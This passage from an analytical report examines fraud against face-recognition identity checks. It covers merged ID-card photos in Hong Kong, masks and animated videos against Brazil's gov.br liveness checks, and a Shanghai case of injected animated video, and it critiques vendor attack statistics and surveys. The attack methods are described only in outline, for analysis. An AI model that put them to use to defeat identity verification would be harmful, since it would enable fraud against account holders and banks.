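A merged photo can match two people because its embedding can lie between theirs. In the earlier example, Anna's template was (2, 1, 2) and Ben's face gave (2, 2, −1), which score only 0.44 against each other. The embedding (4, 3, 1) lies exactly halfway between them. Its score against Anna is (8 + 3 + 2) / (√26 × 3), or about 0.85, and its score against Ben is the same, so both pass the threshold of 0.80. A real blend will not land exactly halfway, but it will still match both people if both scores pass the threshold.

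The bank's software compared the card photo only with the scammer's selfie, so blending in the cardholder's face did not help the card pass that comparison. It may have helped the card get past staff or other checks. Where the group had swapped the whole photo, the face matcher correctly matched two pictures of the same person, and the failure was in the document check.

iProov and Brightside present the Hong Kong applications as using the same technique as the ABN AMRO fraud. On the police account, though, the selfie showed the scammer's real face. A spoof detector that looked for a live person would probably have passed it, so liveness detection, which iProov recommends, would have done little against this group.

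A trusted picture of the cardholder would have been a better defence. Francis Fong Po-kiu of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation told Ma, in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications*, that banks cannot verify the faces of all Hongkongers. If a selfie matches a false card, the bank has nothing else to compare them with. Experts therefore urged banks to verify new customers through a government platform.

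Police later arrested 22 people over similar applications made between September 2024 and April 2025. This group, too, allegedly merged its members' features with the photos on lost cards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* reports that the group succeeded in 19 of 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms. Fox News reported that an earlier group used AI to make at least 20 loan applications. Lenders approved one, for about $8,900.

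| Hong Kong case | Applications | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrests, loans made with AI | At least 20 | 1 (5% or less) |
| Arrests of April 2025, accounts | 44 | 30 (68%) |
| Arrest of 22 people, accounts | 23 | 19 (83%) |

The figures are unusually useful because they include failures, but they don't prove that face checks became easier to beat. A lender also considers income and debts, so it can refuse a loan to someone who has passed the face check. Police are more likely to find a group whose accounts turn up in other frauds, and a group that always fails opens no accounts. The success rate is therefore probably higher among groups police catch than among everyone who tries.

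Police said that the 22 suspects had laundered about HK$190 million. That money passed through 18 accounts that belonged to paid helpers, so it does not measure losses from AI-altered pictures. The Standard connects the 19 fraudulently opened accounts with loan and credit card applications worth about HK$220,000 and with frauds that cost victims HK$1.68 million. Together these come to about HK$1.9 million, or about 1% of the amount laundered.

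All three Hong Kong accounts rest on what police alleged at the time of the arrests.

### Government accounts in Brazil

An attacker who takes over a government account can reach far more than one bank's services. Brazil's gov.br platform, which the federal government launched in July 2019, gives citizens one account for all its digital services (Correio da Manhã, 2025). On 13 May 2025, the Federal Police began Operation Face Off against a group they suspected of getting into these accounts by imitating the owners' faces. Officers carried out five temporary arrest warrants and 16 searches, according to Brownpipe's blog.

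Souza Júnior (2025), in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, a newspaper opinion piece, puts the number of accounts at about 3,000 and lists the methods as deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) describes artificial blinks, smiles and head turns that got past the liveness check. It says the group collected money owed to other people and took out loans in their names through Meu INSS, the social security app.

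If these descriptions are accurate, the attack defeated both the matcher and the spoof detector, unlike the swapped photos in Hong Kong. It would also confirm, outside the laboratory, that software can animate a face to follow simple prompts. Any masks used were presentation attacks, but the videos may not have been, because it is unclear how they reached the system. The detailed claims come from commentary on the operation, and the warrants show only that police had grounds for suspicion.

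The count of three thousand accounts also excludes failed attempts, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Nor does it distinguish accounts compromised with a false face from those compromised with a stolen password or by other means.

O Popular, also in Brazil, reported police raids in Goiânia and São Paulo against people suspected of using AI to try to fool the face recognition on 259 accounts at a digital bank. These were attempts, so it would be wrong to call them hacked accounts or add them to the 3,000 from gov.br. Earlier, in October 2024, police in the Federal District broke up a gang that specialised in getting into bank accounts. Jornal Empresas & Negócios cites that operation, called DeGenerative AI, as evidence that private companies face the same problem as the state.

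### Vietnam, Shanghai and Fideuram

In 2025, Vietnamese police alleged that a money-laundering ring had used AI-generated face data to pass banks' checks on transfers. Launderers often control accounts that belong to other people, and a face check on large transfers is meant to stop them from moving money without the account holder. The allegation therefore concerns existing accounts rather than false applications. "Face data" could mean either a video played on a screen or an injected file, so the case adds little evidence about the method of attack.

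In 2021, Shanghai prosecutors described how two men had allegedly fooled a government face check to issue false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The men had bought high-resolution photos and personal details. They used software to animate the photos so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, and a modified phone sent the video to the system instead of the camera's picture.

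This was an injection attack. It shows that criminals could get past simple movement prompts with animated still photos several years before today's face-swapping software. The account comes from the prosecutors who charged the men, so it is an accusation, although it is more specific than most police announcements.

The €95 million fraud at Fideuram, an Italian private bank, belongs in another category. Reports of the case, which became public in 2026, describe criminals deceiving people, not a biometric model accepting a false face or voice. Criminals who can persuade someone to send money don't need to get past a biometric check. Including the loss in a total for attacks on face and voice logins would raise that total above the combined sums in the ABN AMRO and Hong Kong cases, without measuring how well the logins work.

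### Blended faces and animated photos

The criminal cases differ in what failed and in how firmly anybody has established it.

| Case | Check that failed | How the false picture arrived | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABN AMRO | Selfie against document | Unknown | One conviction, one further suspect |
| Hong Kong, April 2025 | Document, then selfie against document | Altered card with a genuine selfie | Arrests |
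| gov.br | Face login with a liveness check | Masks and videos, route of the videos unknown | Arrest and search warrants |
| Vietnam | Face check on bank transfers | Unknown | Police allegation |
| Shanghai | Government face check | Injected video | Charges |

Most of the methods involve stolen or lost documents, blended faces or animated photos. None of the reports mentions an adversarial example. A blended face does not need to be optimised against a particular matcher. Repeatedly adjusting a blend until a bank accepted it would be a crude search against the matcher, but no report describes anyone doing this.

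Criminals may use adversarial examples without investigators recognising them. An injected picture can look ordinary, since very faint changes were enough to fool face recognition in the digital tests by Sharif and colleagues. If a bank stores a compressed copy of the selfie, the compression may also remove some of the evidence.

Prosecutors can prove fraud without explaining why the matcher produced a high score, so investigators have little reason to find out. In Amsterdam, prosecutors relied on bank cards, cash deposits and chat messages. In civil disputes, banks may disclose even less. *Fraudes na abertura de contas digitais e assinatura biométrica facial*, a Brazilian legal article, says that banks often respond to claims about fraudulent accounts by producing a selfie or an internal authentication report. It argues that a picture on file does not prove that the customer agreed to anything,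 or that the process was sound and traceable. A court that receives only the picture also cannot determine how someone made it.

Many successful attacks never reach a court. The ABN AMRO fraud was discovered because of a mistake that any employee could see. If an attacker avoided such mistakes, the bank might be left with an unpaid debt and never suspect the selfie.

The absence of adversarial examples from these records is weak evidence that fraudsters don't use them. This section covers nine cases, counting the three in Hong Kong and the three in Brazil separately. Suppose that a fifth of such frauds used an adversarial example and that investigators identified and reported one in ten of those. The chance that a given case would mention one is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, and the chance that none of the nine would is 0.98⁹, or about 83%. If investigators identified and reported every one, the chance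 of seeing none would be 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The records are therefore informative only if investigators are good at spotting these attacks, and there is little reason to think they are.

The success of crude methods is better evidence that adversarial examples are rare in crime. In Hong Kong, 15 applications allegedly passed after the group replaced one photo with another. Someone who can do that has no obvious reason to train a substitute matcher. This evidence would be weaker if banks blocked the simpler methods.

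### Attack counts from companies that sell detection

A handful of cases cannot show whether attacks are becoming more common, so articles on the subject usually cite figures from vendors. iProov reports that injection attacks on iPhones and other iOS devices rose by 1,151% year over year in the second half of 2025. That is about 12.5 times as many attacks, but without the starting figure, a reader cannot tell whether the count rose from 10 to 125 or from 10,000 to 125,100.

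A count of attacks is also different from a count of frauds. Suppose a vendor blocks 1,000 attacks in one year while 100 others get through, and the next year it blocks 12,510 while 50 get through. Its blocked attacks have risen by 1,151%, but successful attacks have halved. The vendor may not know about those 50, because it can count only the attacks it detects or a client reports later. If it improves its detector, its count will rise even when criminals do nothing new.

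One person with an automated tool can submit the same false video hundreds of times, and a vendor might count this as one attack or hundreds. A new client in a business that attracts fraud, such as a cryptocurrency exchange, can also raise the vendor's total. To correct for growth in customers, a vendor would have to divide attacks by the number of checks it performed.

Brightside mentions another common figure, that deepfakes make up roughly one in five biometric fraud attempts. This is a share of fraud attempts, and most people who take a selfie for a bank are not committing fraud. If a service ran a million checks and identified 10,000 as fraudulent, one in five would be 2,000 deepfakes, or 0.2% of all checks.

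The share of deepfakes can also rise when their number stays the same. If criminals stopped using printed photos and fraud attempts fell from 10,000 to 4,000, the same 2,000 deepfakes would make up half of the attempts instead of a fifth. A journalist could then report that the share of deepfakes had more than doubled, although fraud attempts had fallen by 60%.

The companies that publish such numbers usually profit from concern about them. iProov ends its post on the ABN AMRO case by inviting readers to book a demonstration. The same post cites a $3.09 billion fine on TD Bank for failures in its money laundering controls, which is not evidence about false faces. iProov also argues that vendors' claims of resilience are "marketing" without independent testing. Readers could reasonably hold vendors' reports of rising attacks to the same standard.

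Brightside warns that most of these figures come from sellers of deepfake detection and that their methods are not comparable. It treats the figures as a sign of the trend's direction and gives more weight to facts verified by a court. This is sensible, but Brightside also has a commercial interest. It sells training against fraudulent phone calls, and its article emphasises the false flat listing and the calls to bank customers, where training might help. Several vendors reporting a rise is some evidence that attempts are increasing, but because they share the same incentive, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers.

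Banks have the best data on successful attacks, but they have reasons to underreport them, since publishing failures may frighten customers and encourage more attempts.

Advertisements for criminal tools provide another indirect measure. Brightside cites MIT Technology Review reporting that found tools for bypassing identity checks on sale in roughly two dozen Telegram channels, with sellers naming well-known banks and exchanges as targets. The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that the tools work, since the sellers may well be defrauding their customers.

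### Surveys

Surveys by organisations that don't sell detection avoid one conflict of interest, but most cover much more than biometric attacks. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 73% of respondents said that they or someone in their network had experienced cyber-enabled fraud during 2025. This category includes ordinary phishing and payment fraud, which don't require defeating face or voice authentication.

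The phrase "or someone in their network" also makes the percentage much larger than the share of people who were defrauded. Suppose each respondent thought of 50 other people, and fraud affected everyone independently at the same rate p. The share answering yes would be:

1 − (1 − p)⁵¹

A rate of 2.5% per person would produce a survey result of about 73%. With networks of 200 people, a rate of about 0.65% would produce the same result. Nobody knows how many people the respondents had in mind, so the survey can't be converted into a fraud rate. Several respondents may also have reported the same friend's case.

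In other surveys, executives report whether they have encountered deepfakes or expect them to become a serious threat. Their answers can explain why companies are buying new defences, but they are poor evidence about attacks. A respondent may count a suspicious video call, a cloned voice on the phone and a rejected selfie as the same thing, and may be unable to confirm that any of them was fake. Executives who have just read about a case like ABN AMRO's may also report more concern even if nothing has changed at their own company.
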